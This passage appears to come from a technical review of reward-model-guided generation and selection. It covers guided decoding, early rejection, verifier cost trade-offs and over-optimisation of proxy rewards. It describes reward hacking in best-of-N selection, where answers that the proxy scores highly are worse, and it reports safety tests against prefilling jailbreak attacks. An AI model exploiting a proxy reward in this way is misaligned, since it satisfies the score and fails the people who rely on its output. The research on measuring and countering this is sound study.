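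With k = 10, an answer of 512 tokens takes 5,120 calls to the reward model. If every call processes the whole answer so far, the reward model processes about 1.3 million tokens in total. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) avoids this with a reward model that reads strictly from left to right, so its stored results for earlier tokens stay valid and each call processes only the new token. This reduces the total to 5,120 tokens, the same as for scoring ten finished answers. Guided decoding still takes much longer than scoring finished answers, because it has to alternate between the two models 512 times, whereas a chip can process a finished answer in one pass.

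### One call per step

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the ten calls per step to one. Its reward model, FaRMA, has the same architecture as a language model. In one call, it processes the text so far and outputs a reward for every token in the vocabulary, so a 512-token answer takes 512 calls, whatever the value of k. The rewards match the response model's tokens only if both models use the same vocabulary. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) had already scored all candidates in one pass, and FaRMA combines this with a new training method.

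On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, FaRMA took an average of 2.99 seconds to write a summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided methods. Across their tests, Rashid and colleagues found FaRMA's output competitive with that of the earlier methods and of models retrained on human preferences.

### Why unfinished answers are hard to score

Developers usually train reward models on complete answers, which doesn't directly constrain the scores of partial ones. Rashid and colleagues point out that those scores can therefore be arbitrary. Even a sensible score for a partial answer is uncertain, because one opening can lead to many different answers.

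One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes, which are answers cut off partway through. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) does this with ordinary preference data, on the assumption that if one answer beats another, its opening is better too. Rashid and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose opening A leads to the best answer in the dataset and to two poor ones, while opening B leads to a single mediocre answer. The dataset compares the mediocre answer with each of the other three. Opening A wins one comparison and loses two, so the reward model learns to score B higher, even though only A leads to the best answer.

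Another approach, controlled decoding, trains the score of an opening to equal the average reward of the answers that the response model would write from it. Rashid and colleagues object to this too, using an example in which opening A leads equally often to an answer worth 6 and one worth −6, while opening B always leads to an answer worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers B. FaRMA instead trains the score of a text to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Applied at every token until the answer ends, this rule gives each opening the score of its best possible completion, so A gets 6 and B gets 4.

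Which opening is better depends on how strongly the rewards guide the rest of the answer. Without further guidance, B is clearly better. Suppose the next token after A determines whether the answer scores 6 or −6, and the rewards predict both outcomes correctly. With β = 0.1, guidance picks the good branch 77% of the time, for an average of 3.2, which is still below B's 4. A is better only when β exceeds about 0.13. Scoring an opening by its best completion therefore makes sense only if later steps are likely to produce that completion.

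A program can also score larger pieces of text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) uses a process reward model on fixed-length blocks of tokens. With blocks of 32 tokens and ten versions of each block, a 512-token answer requires 160 reward calls instead of 5,120. But the response model writes 5,120 tokens instead of 512, so this helps most when writing takes little compute compared with scoring.

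Looking ahead avoids scoring unfinished answers. The response model completes the answer from each candidate token, and an ordinary reward model scores the result. Doing this for ten candidates at every step of a 512-token answer would mean generating about 1.3 million tokens, enough for 2,555 full answers. *GenARM* (2024) points out how much computation this requires and instead trains a reward model that gives each token its own reward. These rewards add up to the answer's total reward. Users can also combine such models to pursue several goals, and *UniARM* (2026) works towards a single model that handles all of them.

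### Dropping weak candidates early

Early stopping uses partial scores only to decide which answers to finish. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts with far more answers than a graphics processor could hold in memory at full length. Each time the memory is nearly full, an ordinary reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the program drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. It then returns the highest-scoring finished answer.

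In one example, a user asks how to hack into a bank account. A refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete, while an answer that began to explain how hackers work went from −1.88 to −0.50. The researchers also generated 1,000 answers to a single prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer that scored lower at that point than the answer that finished with the highest score would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens, but nobody knows that threshold in advance.

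With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on one processor reached a reward that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 processors to match. Part of this advantage may come from better software, because Sun and colleagues built an efficient system for their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers, so there are fewer chances to drop them partway through.

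A smaller example separates the benefit of early stopping from that of better software. Suppose a response model writes 16 answers of 512 tokens each, and the program drops half of them after 128 tokens. The total is

8 × 128 + 8 × 512 = 5,120 tokens,

compared with 8,192 for all 16 in full, a saving of 37.5%. The same 5,120 tokens would also pay for ten complete answers, so early stopping is worthwhile only if it beats best-of-10.

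Rejecting answers early risks dropping one that starts badly but would have finished best. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple model of this risk. If every token adds an independent amount to the score, the correlation between partial and final scores is the square root of the fraction written. The correlation is therefore 0.5 after a quarter of the answer and 0.8 after 64%.

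If scores also follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.5, then about one time in six, the eight dropped answers include the one that would have scored highest. But the best survivor usually isn't much worse. Its score averages about 1.68 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best of all 16 and 1.54 for the best of ten. Early stopping therefore beats best-of-10 here, though it needs 24 reward scores instead of ten. If the correlation were below roughly 0.2, best-of-10 would be about as good or better.

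Cheshmi and colleagues measured much higher correlations, above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64, but their final score is for one reasoning step, not the whole answer. For a 512-token answer, the square-root formula predicts a correlation of only 0.25 after 32 tokens. In a step-by-step search on maths problems, dropping weak candidates partway through each step reduced compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9, with no loss of accuracy.

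They also prove that the chance of dropping the best of N candidates is at most (N − 1) × e^(−Δ²/4σ²), where Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. With 16 candidates, this bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless Δ is at least 3.3 times σ. The runner-up will often be closer than that, but losing the best answer to a close runner-up does little harm.

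Even a perfect score would miss some answers that look unpromising partway through but end correctly. *PS-PPO* (2026) took answers to maths problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, cut each one partway through and had the model complete it 32 times. Of the answers that had originally ended correctly, 16.9% led to a correct result in fewer than 80% of the new completions when cut at half their length. When cut at three quarters, 7.1% did. Some of these openings still had a good chance of success, such as 75%, but a program that drops answers after a quarter of their length has even less text to judge.

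### Better signals and second chances

Newer methods replace the reward model with a score computed from the response model's internal state. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on called STOP to estimate an unfinished answer's chance of success. They made the training labels by having the response model continue each unfinished answer many times (32 in one setting) and counting how often it succeeded. At inference time, the program adds special tokens to the unfinished answer, and the add-on computes a score from the stored results for the earlier text. This takes very little extra compute because the model has already processed that text.

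In the main test, the response model started 64 answers to each problem, and the program kept the eight with the best scores after 2,048 tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME problems, token use fell by 71.6%. Most of that reduction comes from finishing eight answers instead of 64, so dropping answers at random would cut token use nearly as much. Accuracy is better evidence that the score works. The eight kept answers were correct 75.4% of the time on average, against 71.0% for all 64. Token confidence, a separate judge model and a text-similarity rule gave between 69.2% and 70.8%, so on this test they were no better than random dropping.

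STOP raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the same problems from 84% to nearly 90% under fixed compute budgets. The set has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of about two.

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to score the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. Its method, STEP, drops the answer with the lowest average score whenever memory is full. In one of the paper's tests with 64 long answers, waiting for memory, which token counts don't include, took about 40% of the total time.

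The difference shows up in results for Qwen3-4B on problems from HMMT, a maths competition:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 64 answers | 57.9% | 1.81 million | 2,055 s |
| DeepConf (drops answers with low confidence) | 62.5% | 1.05 million | 1,313 s |
| STEP | 64.2% | 1.13 million | 856 s |

STEP used slightly more tokens than DeepConf but took about a third less time. Liang and colleagues report that it reduced the total time per problem by 45% to 70% on average compared with majority voting. The benefit was much smaller where answers were shorter. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the time for the same model fell only from 252 to 223 seconds, and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.5%.

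Some answers have a good opening and a bad ending, and dropping them wastes the good part. In *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that repairs such answers. It ranks the candidates, keeps the top ones, drops the bottom ones and repairs those in between. With ten candidates and the default thresholds, it keeps five, drops three and repairs two. To repair an answer, it finds the first point where the answer's score falls, deletes the text after that point and has the response model write a new ending at a higher temperature.

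Pu and colleagues report that the method does better than speculative rejection at small budgets and is about as accurate as best-of-N while using far fewer tokens. They also prove that it needs fewer samples than simple rejection, by a factor of 1.28 in one test. That factor depends largely on the chosen thresholds, because the researchers count any answer ranked in roughly the top half as a success.

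The best rule for keeping a repaired answer also depends on the reward model. On 500 maths problems, keeping a repair only if it ranked highly among all the candidates worked best, with 54.4% correct against 51.6% for comparing it only with its earlier version. On GPQA, where the reward model was noisier, comparing it with its earlier version was better, at 32.4% against 29.7%. The reported GPQA accuracies are all multiples of 1/148, so this gap is probably only four questions.

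In such a system, scoring can take longer than writing the first drafts. With 100 candidates per maths problem, the reward model took 13.5 seconds of the 29.8-second total, the first drafts 11.0 and the repairs 5.1. The reward model was nearly as large as the response model (7 billion parameters against 8 billion), so a smaller reward model could have saved a lot of time.

### Steering with the reward model's gradient

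Dropping and repairing candidates still relies on the response model to come up with something good. Lin and Zhang use the reward model to suggest words as well. Their method, gradient-guided reward optimization (GGRO), works on a single answer:

1. At each token, compute the entropy of the response model's prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If it is above a threshold, the model is uncertain and the program intervenes. A threshold of 1.5, one of the settings tested, equals the entropy of about 4.5 equally likely tokens.
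2. Compute the gradient of the reward, which estimates how the score would change if each possible token stood at that position. Insert the token that this estimate favours most, called a nudging token.
3. Let the response model continue until the next uncertain position.
4. Repeat the last two steps a few times for the same segment, and keep the version with the highest reward.

Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-64, using Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The safety test used a prefilling attack, in which an attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

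| Test | Response model alone | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions in many subjects) | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The gradient matters most for safety. When Lin and Zhang removed it and sampled several versions of each segment instead, accuracy was still 93.0% on ARC-Challenge and 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. Choosing among these versions therefore accounts for most of the improvement on those two tests. But the rate of successful attacks rose to 38.0%, because sampling rarely produces a refusal when the response model is unlikely to write one.

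GGRO took 367 minutes to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64. It was slower on dialogue replies of at most 150 tokens, taking 252 minutes compared with 201. With a 3-billion-parameter response model and a weaker reward model, it tied with best-of-64 on ARC-Challenge and was only 0.4 points ahead on MMLU-Pro.

### What works through a text-only interface

Most of these methods need more than the text of an answer.

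| Method | What it needs from the response model |
|---|---|
| Reward-guided decoding, including FaRMA | Token probabilities at every step, and control over which token comes next |
| Block search and Selective Regenerative Decoding | The ability to continue from a given partial answer |
| Speculative rejection | The ability to read unfinished answers and stop them |
| STOP and STEP | Hidden states or other stored results, so in practice the weights |
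| GGRO | Token probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the ability to insert tokens; also the reward model's weights, for the gradient |

A customer using an ordinary text interface could apply only the basic idea of speculative rejection. If the interface sends text as the model writes it, the customer can start 16 requests, score the partial answers and cancel the weakest. This saves money only if the provider stops charging when a request is cancelled. It also works poorly with models that hide their reasoning, because they may generate most of their tokens before any text arrives to score. The customer also wouldn't get the memory savings behind the 16-to-32-processor result, since the provider owns the hardware. Filtering prompts before generation avoids these problems because it needs no access to unfinished answers.

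## Cheap scores against trained reward models for the same money

Customers of ordinary text interfaces mostly pay for complete answers and then choose among them. With a fixed budget, they can score many answers with a cheap score or fewer answers with a more accurate, expensive one. The better option depends on how much more accurate the expensive score is and how its price compares with the price of an answer.

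### Accuracy against number of answers

For answers to a single prompt, suppose that true quality and the score are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. Best-of-N then improves on a single random answer by

gain = ρ × E(N)

standard deviations of true quality. As before, E(N) is the average maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four answers and 1.77 for sixteen. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this by writing quality as ρ times the score plus an independent error. The choice depends only on the scores, so the chosen answer's error is zero on average, and its expected quality is ρ times its expected score.

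Suppose a simple rule has a correlation of 0.4 with true quality and a reference reward model has 0.7. Choosing among 16 answers with the rule gains 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71, and choosing among four with the reward model gains 0.7 × 1.03 = 0.72. The gains are almost equal, so the choice depends on price. If the rule is free, using it means paying for 16 answers, while using the reward model means paying for four answers and four scores. The reward model is therefore cheaper as long as one score costs less than three answers.

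That limit rises quickly with the quality the user wants:

| Answers with ρ = 0.7 | Gain | Answers needed with ρ = 0.4 | Price of one score at which both cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 4 | 1 answer |
| 4 | 0.72 | 17 | 3 answers |
| 8 | 1.00 | 95 | 11 answers |
| 16 | 1.24 | 600 | 36 answers |

Reddy M and Karmakar also give N^(1/ρ²) as a shortcut for the number of answers an imperfect scorer needs to match a perfect one with N answers. The shortcut holds only for very large N. At ρ = 0.5 and N between 4 and 16, it gives 8 to 24 times the correct number. Numbers calculated from the exact averages, as in the table, matched their simulations to within 3.4%.

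A reward model that reads an answer in one pass usually takes far less compute than generating the answer, so by this calculation it is nearly always worth using. The exceptions are very large scorers, such as the 70-billion-parameter one in the BEACON experiments, and scorers that generate text. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested a verifier that writes out its checks, 32 per answer, on MATH problems answered by Llama-3.1-8B. It needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much compute to beat the best voting result by 3.8%.

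The formula assumes that answers are independent draws and that ρ is the same for every prompt. Most importantly, it assumes that errors are no worse among the top scores than elsewhere. Best-of-N always picks the top score, so if high scores are less reliable than average ones, the formula overstates the gain.

Mixing different prompts when measuring ρ inflates it, as with the prompt predictors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from software repairs written by an AI agent. A correct repair outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when both came from the same task.

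Ordinary correlation can also mislead. Reddy M and Karmakar had language models score programs without running them. The models used few distinct scores, and the correlation with test results was only about 0.12. Yet with 32 candidates, the programs they chose were 74% as good as a perfect scorer's choices. That ratio overstates the models' skill, because a random program would also have had some value. Rank correlation, combined with the actual spread of program quality, predicted the ratio with a median error of 4.1%. Rank correlation is the safer measure for best-of-N because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

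### When more answers can't replace a better scorer

The normal model has no upper limit: a weak scorer can always catch up with enough answers. This is wrong for answers that are simply right or wrong when the scorer only accepts or rejects them. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, t the chance that the scorer accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The user picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none. Iyengar derives the exact chance of success:

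A = tp + f(1 − p)

success = (tp / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

A is the chance that the scorer accepts an answer, and tp / A is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the scorer accepts at least one, but doesn't change that share.

If 30% of answers are correct and a scorer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the user succeeds 58% of the time with four answers and 66% with sixteen. Sampling more than sixteen doesn't improve on 66%. A second scorer that accepts the same share of correct answers but only 5% of wrong ones gives 68% with four. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the term "verifier gain" for the improvement over a single answer when resampling is unlimited. The gain here is 36 points for the first scorer and 59 for the second.

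The values of p, t and f vary between tasks, so Iyengar estimates them from a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, and then plans how to spend the budget on new tasks. Across tests in maths, science, programming and software repair, some version of this method, called SPLIT, always came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one of its answers.

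More judging doesn't reliably help either. Taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of one made almost no difference on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra calls mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA's science questions, the same change added 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 with 64.

The ranking of scorers also changed between MATH-500 and GPQA. Selecting answers with a score that combines many reward models and judges gave correct answers to 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges alone. On GPQA, the combined score reached about 43%, while a single judge call reached 46% to 49%. A scorer's accuracy on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that it is worth buying for another.

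The user should also check how accurate a free majority vote is before paying for a scorer. In tests on questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that no verifier beat the majority vote where the vote was right more than about 87% of the time.

### SELF-POT: charging for every call

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the cost of every call in dollars, including calls to a judge. They used their benchmark, SELF-POT, to test five low-cost reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. The 350 tasks were 60 competition maths problems, 100 programming contest problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 jobs in a computer terminal.

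For maths and programming, each model wrote three candidates, then read all three and chose the best. Yang and colleagues then applied cheaper selection rules to the same saved candidates, so any difference in results comes from the selection. The programming problems include public examples (sample inputs with their expected outputs). One rule is to run each program on these examples and keep the one that passes the most, or the earliest if there is a tie.

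With five models and 100 programming problems, there were 500 attempts:

| Selection rule | Correct submissions |
|---|---|
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge, or the first non-empty program if the judge returns nothing usable | 437 |
| Public examples, first two candidates only | 448 |
| Public examples, with the judge called only for ties | 452 |
| Public examples, all three candidates | 453 |
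| Perfect selection | 457 |

Most of the lost submissions came from attempts where the judge stage gave no usable choice and the system submitted nothing. These losses made paying for two more candidates and a judge seem worse than taking single answers, which got 419 right in a separate run. Keeping the first non-empty program when the judge gave no usable choice recovered 61 correct submissions at no extra cost. The like-for-like comparison between the judge and the public examples is therefore 453 to 437.

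Those 16 submissions all come from the 98 attempts that had both correct and incorrect programs. Selecting by the public examples gave a correct program in 94 of these, compared with 78 for the judge with the fallback. Removing the judge also cut the bill by 12% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 49% (Flash). The rule requires running the programs, which took about 14 minutes in total on a local machine and isn't included in the dollar figures.

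Using the judge to break ties added nothing, although ties were very common. Programs tied for the top public score in 465 attempts, but the judge's choice could matter in only 13 of them, because in the rest the tied programs were either all correct or all wrong.

In this test, a better scorer could have added at most four correct submissions, so further spending would have to go towards better candidates. A third candidate was already poor value, because it added only five correct submissions out of 500 and raised the cost per problem by 33% to 56%, depending on the model.

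Maths problems have no public examples, so the free alternative is a vote among the three answers. On the 292 complete sets of candidates, judging with the fallback got 186 right and voting got 182. The difference is well within chance, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 4.1 points better for judging. Voting was 12% to 21% cheaper. Over all the sets, the judge cost about $13, or more than $3 for each of its four additional correct answers. Voting cost about $0.30 per correct answer, including the cost of generating the candidates.

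A better scorer could have gained more here than in programming. Voting selected a correct candidate in 182 of the 209 sets that contained one. The judge selected a correct candidate in few of the remaining 27, and for Qwen3-Next-80B it did slightly worse than the vote overall.

### Buying one answer from a stronger model

The money for extra samples and scores could also buy a single answer from a better model. Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, for this comparison. On the maths problems, the best of the low-cost models was Flash:

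| Method | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| Flash, vote among three | 83.3% | $0.144 |
| Flash, three answers and a judge | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |

Selection improved Flash by ten points, but Opus was more accurate and, at the peak Flash rates used in the table, cheaper. At the off-peak rate, which is about half as much, voting costs $0.072 and judging $0.088. Both then cost less than Opus, so they make sense for someone who can accept more errors.

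On programming, Flash alone solved 99% of the problems at $0.013 each, so selection could improve little. Opus solved 93% at $0.028, but six of its seven failures came from using a software library that the grading system lacked. With the library installed, it also reached 99%. A large gain from selection can be misleading. Selecting with public examples raised GLM-5 from 66% to 87%, but it cost $0.306 per problem, more than twenty times the price of a single Flash answer, and still solved fewer problems than Flash.

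Neither extra samples nor self-review raised average success on the workflow and terminal tasks. Actions in an app may be irreversible, so the models compared plans and carried out only one. Some models often failed to produce a plan or a choice in the required format, so these results are weak evidence of how well plan comparison works when it runs properly. Opus completed 92.5% of the workflows in one attempt, while Flash completed 51.2% with its best method.

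### Spreading fixed costs over queries

A trained scorer has a fixed cost F for labels and training, which is spent before the first query. If the scorer then saves d per query compared with the alternative, it breaks even after F / d queries.

SCATR's small hidden-state scorer, for example, uses a calibration set of 2,624 programs. Generating them would cost about $66 at SELF-POT's price for GPT-OSS-120B, $0.025 per programming answer. This estimate assumes that testing the programs to label them and training the scorer are free. It applies to someone who runs this open model at close to the hosted price.

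How soon the scorer pays for itself depends on what it replaces. GPT-OSS-120B's judge stage cost $0.010 per programming problem. Other judges are cheaper. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) gives costs at November 2026 list prices, including $2.00 per 1,000 judgments for Gemini-3.8-Flash and $0.10 for JEV. JEV is a decision model, a kind of model with no charge for output tokens. The table assumes three candidates per query, each judged once. The last column adds an assumed $1 per label for tasks that need human labelling.

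| What the scorer replaces | Saving per query | Break-even with free labels | Break-even at $1 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B's own judge stage | $0.0100 | 6,600 queries | 270,000 queries |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash as judge | $0.0060 | 11,000 queries | 450,000 queries |
| JEV as judge | $0.0003 | 220,000 queries | 9 million queries |

The last two rows use prices for judging contact-centre material. Long programs would cost more to judge, so a custom scorer would break even sooner. Even so, one that replaces a decision model will rarely pay for itself through savings alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar price gap, with three language-model judges costing 29 to 325 times as much as the decision model Jev Choice. A custom scorer may still be worthwhile if it is more accurate. In the contact-centre tests, JEV's κ, which measures chance-corrected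 agreement, was 0.38, compared with 0.56 and 0.64 for the two generative judges.

Choosing which outputs to label can reduce the fixed cost. In an artificial programming task, Reddy M and Karmakar labelled the programs that the current scorer ranked highest, retrained the scorer, and repeated. A scorer trained on 300 of these labels selected programs better than one trained on 3,000 labels of random programs. At $1 per label, that would save $2,700. The method failed with a very weak scorer on real code, where 240 such labels did no better than 720 random ones. It is therefore more suitable for improving a decent scorer than for starting from nothing.

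### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Unlike SELF-POT's maths and programming tasks, open-ended requests such as writing a cover letter have no checkable answers. For these, a user may have to pick a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, which is usually how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one.

The normal model links this accuracy to ρ. For two random answers to the same prompt, the chance that the scorer ranks them correctly is

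accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

A ρ of 0.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 63%, and a ρ of 0.7 to 75%. In the opening example, those 12 points of accuracy helped as much as going from four answers to sixteen. But a ρ estimated from benchmark accuracy will usually be too high, because benchmarks often pair a good answer with a deliberately bad one, while sixteen answers from one model can be close in quality.

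*RewardBench 2* provides the best evidence that benchmark scores predict best-of-N results. In its experiment, 113 reward models each chose among the same 16 candidates for prompts from seven tests, including maths, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. It was weaker for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. The reward models also ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so someone choosing between two models near the top can't expect the benchmark to separate them as reliably.

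*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, although it can be a worse choice for training than a less accurate one. Real reward models are far from perfectly accurate, and two with equal accuracy can perform differently in best-of-N if they make different mistakes, because misranking poor answers hardly affects the result but misranking the best ones does.

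There is less evidence from open-ended requests. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared three ways of training a reward model and had each model pick the best of four answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The three methods ranked in the same order as they did on pairwise accuracy, and the best one picked the top answer 2.22 points more often than the simplest one. The matching order is encouraging, but with only three methods it could easily have occurred by chance.

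Individual taste appears harder to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions on subjects such as art and lifestyle, each with two generally good answers, only one of which met the user's wishes. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs and again by the answers they chose in best-of-16, which a larger language model graded against the user's criteria. The rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two older personalised benchmarks.

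Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts a reward model's practical value, mainly because it did better on measures that emphasise the top of the ranking. But with six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The narrow error margins they give for each model's accuracy show that the benchmark ranking is fairly stable, but not that it holds under best-of-N. So for personal preferences, a user has little reason to pay more for a reward model because of its benchmark rank.

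Benchmark accuracy is also the wrong measure for deciding which queries deserve extra samples or a stronger model, which requires comparing scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained otherwise identical reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without this information ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version kept the top 30% of answers from all prompts together, people had rated the answers kept by the version without the information 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

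## When harder selection makes answers worse

A reward model's pairwise accuracy is an average over all kinds of answers, but best-of-N returns only top-ranked answers. If the scores for those answers are unreliable, drawing more answers can lower the quality of the returned answers even while their scores keep rising. This is called over-optimisation, and scores that take little compute to produce are especially prone to it because they tend to have larger errors.

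### The winner's curse

Best-of-N has a bias similar to what economists call the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid for the right to drill in the same place, the highest bid often comes from the company that most overestimated the amount of oil, so the winner tends to overpay. Likewise, the answer with the highest score is probably good, but its score is probably too high, and the expected error in that score grows with the number of answers.

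The highest-scoring answer can be overrated and still be the best choice available. In the normal model from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.4 between score and quality, the winner among 16 answers scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only 0.71 above. Among 1,000 answers, the figures are 3.24 and 1.30, so the overestimate nearly doubles but quality still rises.

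Quality falls only if the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than answers with somewhat lower scores. A rule that rewards length could easily produce this pattern. Longer answers to a technical question may be better up to a point, but the longest of 64 may be long because the response model repeated itself. Trained reward models are also at risk because they learn from typical answers, and a large N makes unusual ones more likely to appear.

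The word-count rule from the FLIP experiments behaved this way, since it helped on IFEval with two answers but did harm with 16.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward followed the curve

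gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

### An example with percentiles

Let u be the percentile of an answer's proxy score, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Suppose true quality equals u for the lowest-scoring 95% of answers and is zero for the highest-scoring 5%.

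Multiplying the density of the best of n answers, n·u^(n−1), by the true quality and integrating from 0 to 0.95 gives

average true quality = n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1).

| Answers drawn (n) | Average proxy percentile | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
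| 32 | 0.97 | 81% | 0.18 |

Using proxy scores to select from 14 or more answers gives a worse result than taking a single answer without scoring. This decline isn't visible in the proxy scores, which are higher with 32 answers than with four.

This proxy would do very well on a benchmark of random answer pairs. It would rank 90% of them correctly, because it goes wrong only when at least one answer is in the top 5%. The normal scorer with a correlation of 0.7 ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but the answers it picks keep improving however many are drawn. Users therefore can't use pairwise accuracy on random answers to determine how many answers are safe to draw.

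### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the setting at which true reward peaks, so that selecting any harder lowers it. In the percentile example the threshold for best-of-n is 4. They present a theorem that applies to any method with a single setting that steadily favours higher proxy scores as it increases. According to the theorem, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which leaves four regimes:

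| Regime | True reward as selection gets harder | A proxy that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | One whose errors are no worse at the top, as in the normal model |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | One that overrates a few bad answers, as in the percentile example |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | One that misranks ordinary answers but recognises excellent ones |
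| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | One that ranks answers backwards |

The theorem is too general as stated, and a small change to the percentile example gives a counterexample. If the top 0.1% of answers by score are perfect, with a true quality of 1, and the rest are unchanged, average quality still peaks at 0.62 with four answers and falls to about 0.09 with 80. But it then rises to 0.63 with 1,000 answers and 0.99 with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The published proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the number of answers.

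For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. This assumption is reasonable for many scores but has to be checked for each one. Khalaf and colleagues also assign the regimes by whether true reward slopes up or down at the two ends of the proxy's ranking, which is only a rough guide. In the original percentile example, quality is flat at zero across the top 5%, which would count as monotonic improvement under their classification.

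### Softer ways to select

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With two answers at percentiles 0.9 and 0.5, it picks the higher-scoring one 60% of the time when λ is 1 and 88% of the time when λ is 5.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, varies the number of answers instead. For each query, it draws one answer plus a random number of extra ones from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest score. The smallest increase in best-of-n is from one answer to two, which raises the average percentile from 0.50 to 0.67. Best-of-Poisson with μ = 0.5 draws 1.5 answers on average and reaches 0.57, so a user can finely adjust both the strength of selection and the average compute.

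Khalaf and colleagues show that, for any average proxy score, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible. Ordinary best-of-4 is within 0.02, however, and a good trade-off between KL divergence and proxy score doesn't guarantee high true quality. In the percentile example, best-of-Poisson's true quality peaks at 0.60 with 4.5 answers on average, slightly below best-of-4.

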